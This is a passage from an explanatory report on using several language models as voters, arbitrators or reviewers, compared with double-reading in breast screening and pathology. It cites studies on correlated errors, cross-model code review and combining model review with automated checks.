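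One compromise is to discuss only the disputed questions. When Nguyen and colleagues stopped as soon as the first three votes agreed, accuracy stayed within 0.4 percentage points of the full procedure, and the average number of model calls fell from nine to between 4.5 and seven. The first votes are also more useful than the last for choosing which answers a doctor should check. With one of the models, when the least certain fifth of the American questions went to a doctor, 10.2 percent of the other answers were wrong if the system ranked the questions by the first votes, compared with 15.5 percent if it used the last.

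When models vote without discussion, their disagreements still warn of possible errors, but the vote cannot correct an error that most of them share. Kohli's panel of nine was right on 72.0 percent of the sentence pairs, and its best member alone on 71.8 percent. On a test of which of two answers is better, the best member scored 95.5 percent and the panel 92.7 percent. Giving more weight to the more accurate judges hardly helped. All nine agreed on 319 sentence pairs and were wrong on 9 percent of those, whereas independent judges would almost never be unanimously wrong. Some of the answers counted as wrong may be reasonable readings of an ambiguous sentence. The panel in *SynthAVE* did beat each of its members, so panels can be useful. Picking the best single judge requires a set of cases whose answers are known.

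A deciding model that only chooses among the answers it is given cannot be right when all of them are wrong. An arbitrator in breast screening has the same limit, because the arbitrator never sees the cancers that both readers missed. Chen gave 330 mathematics problems to 67 models, and all of them failed on 17, so no vote or choice among their answers could score above about 95 percent. The correlations between pairs of models would have predicted only about seven such problems, so measuring models two at a time understates how often a large panel fails together. A deciding model that works out its own answer can still be right when the whole panel is wrong.

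Below the limit, the difficulty is recognising which model is right. On Chen's harder questions, the best model scored 85 percent, but at least one of 15 models was right on 97 percent. On the easier mixed set, Chen tested several programs that used only the question to choose which model to trust, and they captured almost none of the possible gain. A deciding model that compared the answers might do better.

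Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Model LLM Code Review*, tested what happens when the second model makes the final decision. On 116 programming problems, a reviewer model read the first model's program without being able to run it, then submitted either the same program or a new version.

| Written by | Reviewed by | Passed before review | Passed after review | Programs fixed | Programs broken |
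| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 71.6% | 89.7% | 26 | 5 |
| GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5 | 71.6% | 84.5% | 21 | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 | 91.4% | 82.8% | 3 | 13 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.4% | 91.4% | 3 | 3 |

GPT-5.5, the weaker writer, produced much better programs after review, even when it reviewed its own work. GPT-5.5's review made Claude's programs worse overall, breaking 13 that worked and repairing three. Having Claude review GPT-5.5's programs gave slightly worse results than having Claude write them alone, and cost about twice as much. In this experiment, choosing the better writer mattered more than adding a reviewer.

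The losses came from letting the reviewer overrule the writer without a check. If both versions had been run and the working one kept, either mixed pair would have solved 109 of the 116 problems (94 percent), more than any of the actual arrangements did. Running the code would settle disagreements much better than another opinion. Where no such test exists, a model choosing between two answers may dismiss correct findings, as the arbitrators in London dismissed many of the software's correct findings.

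### Where the comparison with people breaks down

Two copies of a model share all their training and differ only in their instructions and in the random choices made while generating text, whereas two radiologists who trained at the same hospital have still led different lives and seen different patients. When Dong ran the Anthropic reviewer at the setting that minimises randomness, its verdict varied between readings for only three of the 110 defective programs, so a second copy at that setting mostly repeats the first opinion.

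A person can't forget a verdict on request, but a model starts afresh in each new session. Song found no clear difference between Claude's combined score when it reviewed its work in a new session (28.6 percent) and when it did so in the conversation where it had written the work (27.1 percent). A second review within that conversation scored clearly lower, at 21.7 percent. A new session removes what the model has read and written about the case, but it doesn't remove the training that led to the mistake.

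Blinding a language-model reviewer takes almost no effort, because the first verdict can simply be left out of the prompt. The reviewer won't see that verdict in paper notes or hear it from colleagues, although it can still infer it if it receives only suspicious cases. As in pathology, a reviewer that isn't told the verdict should still get the background. When Dong told the OpenAI reviewer more clearly which step of a scientific problem the code was meant to solve, it flagged 36 percent of the correct programs instead of 69 percent, and 73 percent of the defective ones instead of 88 percent.

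Designers can also keep the first model from knowing that its work will be checked. Researchers could run the same task with and without a sentence about a later review to measure whether the first model is less careful when it expects one. This is hard to do with people.

Language models also make rereading easy. Dong had the OpenAI reviewer read each short program eight times with no memory of its earlier readings, which no screening programme could ask of a radiologist reading mammograms. One reading caught 10.7 percent of the defective programs, and eight together caught 30.0 percent, compared with about 60 percent if the readings had been independent. Twenty readings by three groups of models caught 48 percent, but 36 percent of the correct programs also drew at least one objection.

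Those objections accumulate because a single one is enough to flag a program, which is the same rule as recalling every woman whom either reader flags. If one program in ten is defective, roughly the rate in Dong's study, eight readings of 1,000 programs would flag 30 defective ones and 144 correct ones, so about 17 percent of the flagged programs would be defective. A similar share of recalled women turn out to have cancer, but the screening programmes find most of the cancers, while the eight readings would miss 70 percent of the defective programs.

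A different kind of check can add more than another reading. Dong planted faults in 140 sets of scientific data. A program that tested the data against its documentation flagged 92 of them, the reviewer model flagged 65, and together they flagged 112. That is close to the 114 or so expected if their misses had been unrelated, and the error correlation was about 0.07. On reported results, a program that traced every number to its source caught all 49 reports that contradicted their own data. It caught none of the 25 in which someone had changed both the report and the data so that they agreed, but the model flagged 23 of those.
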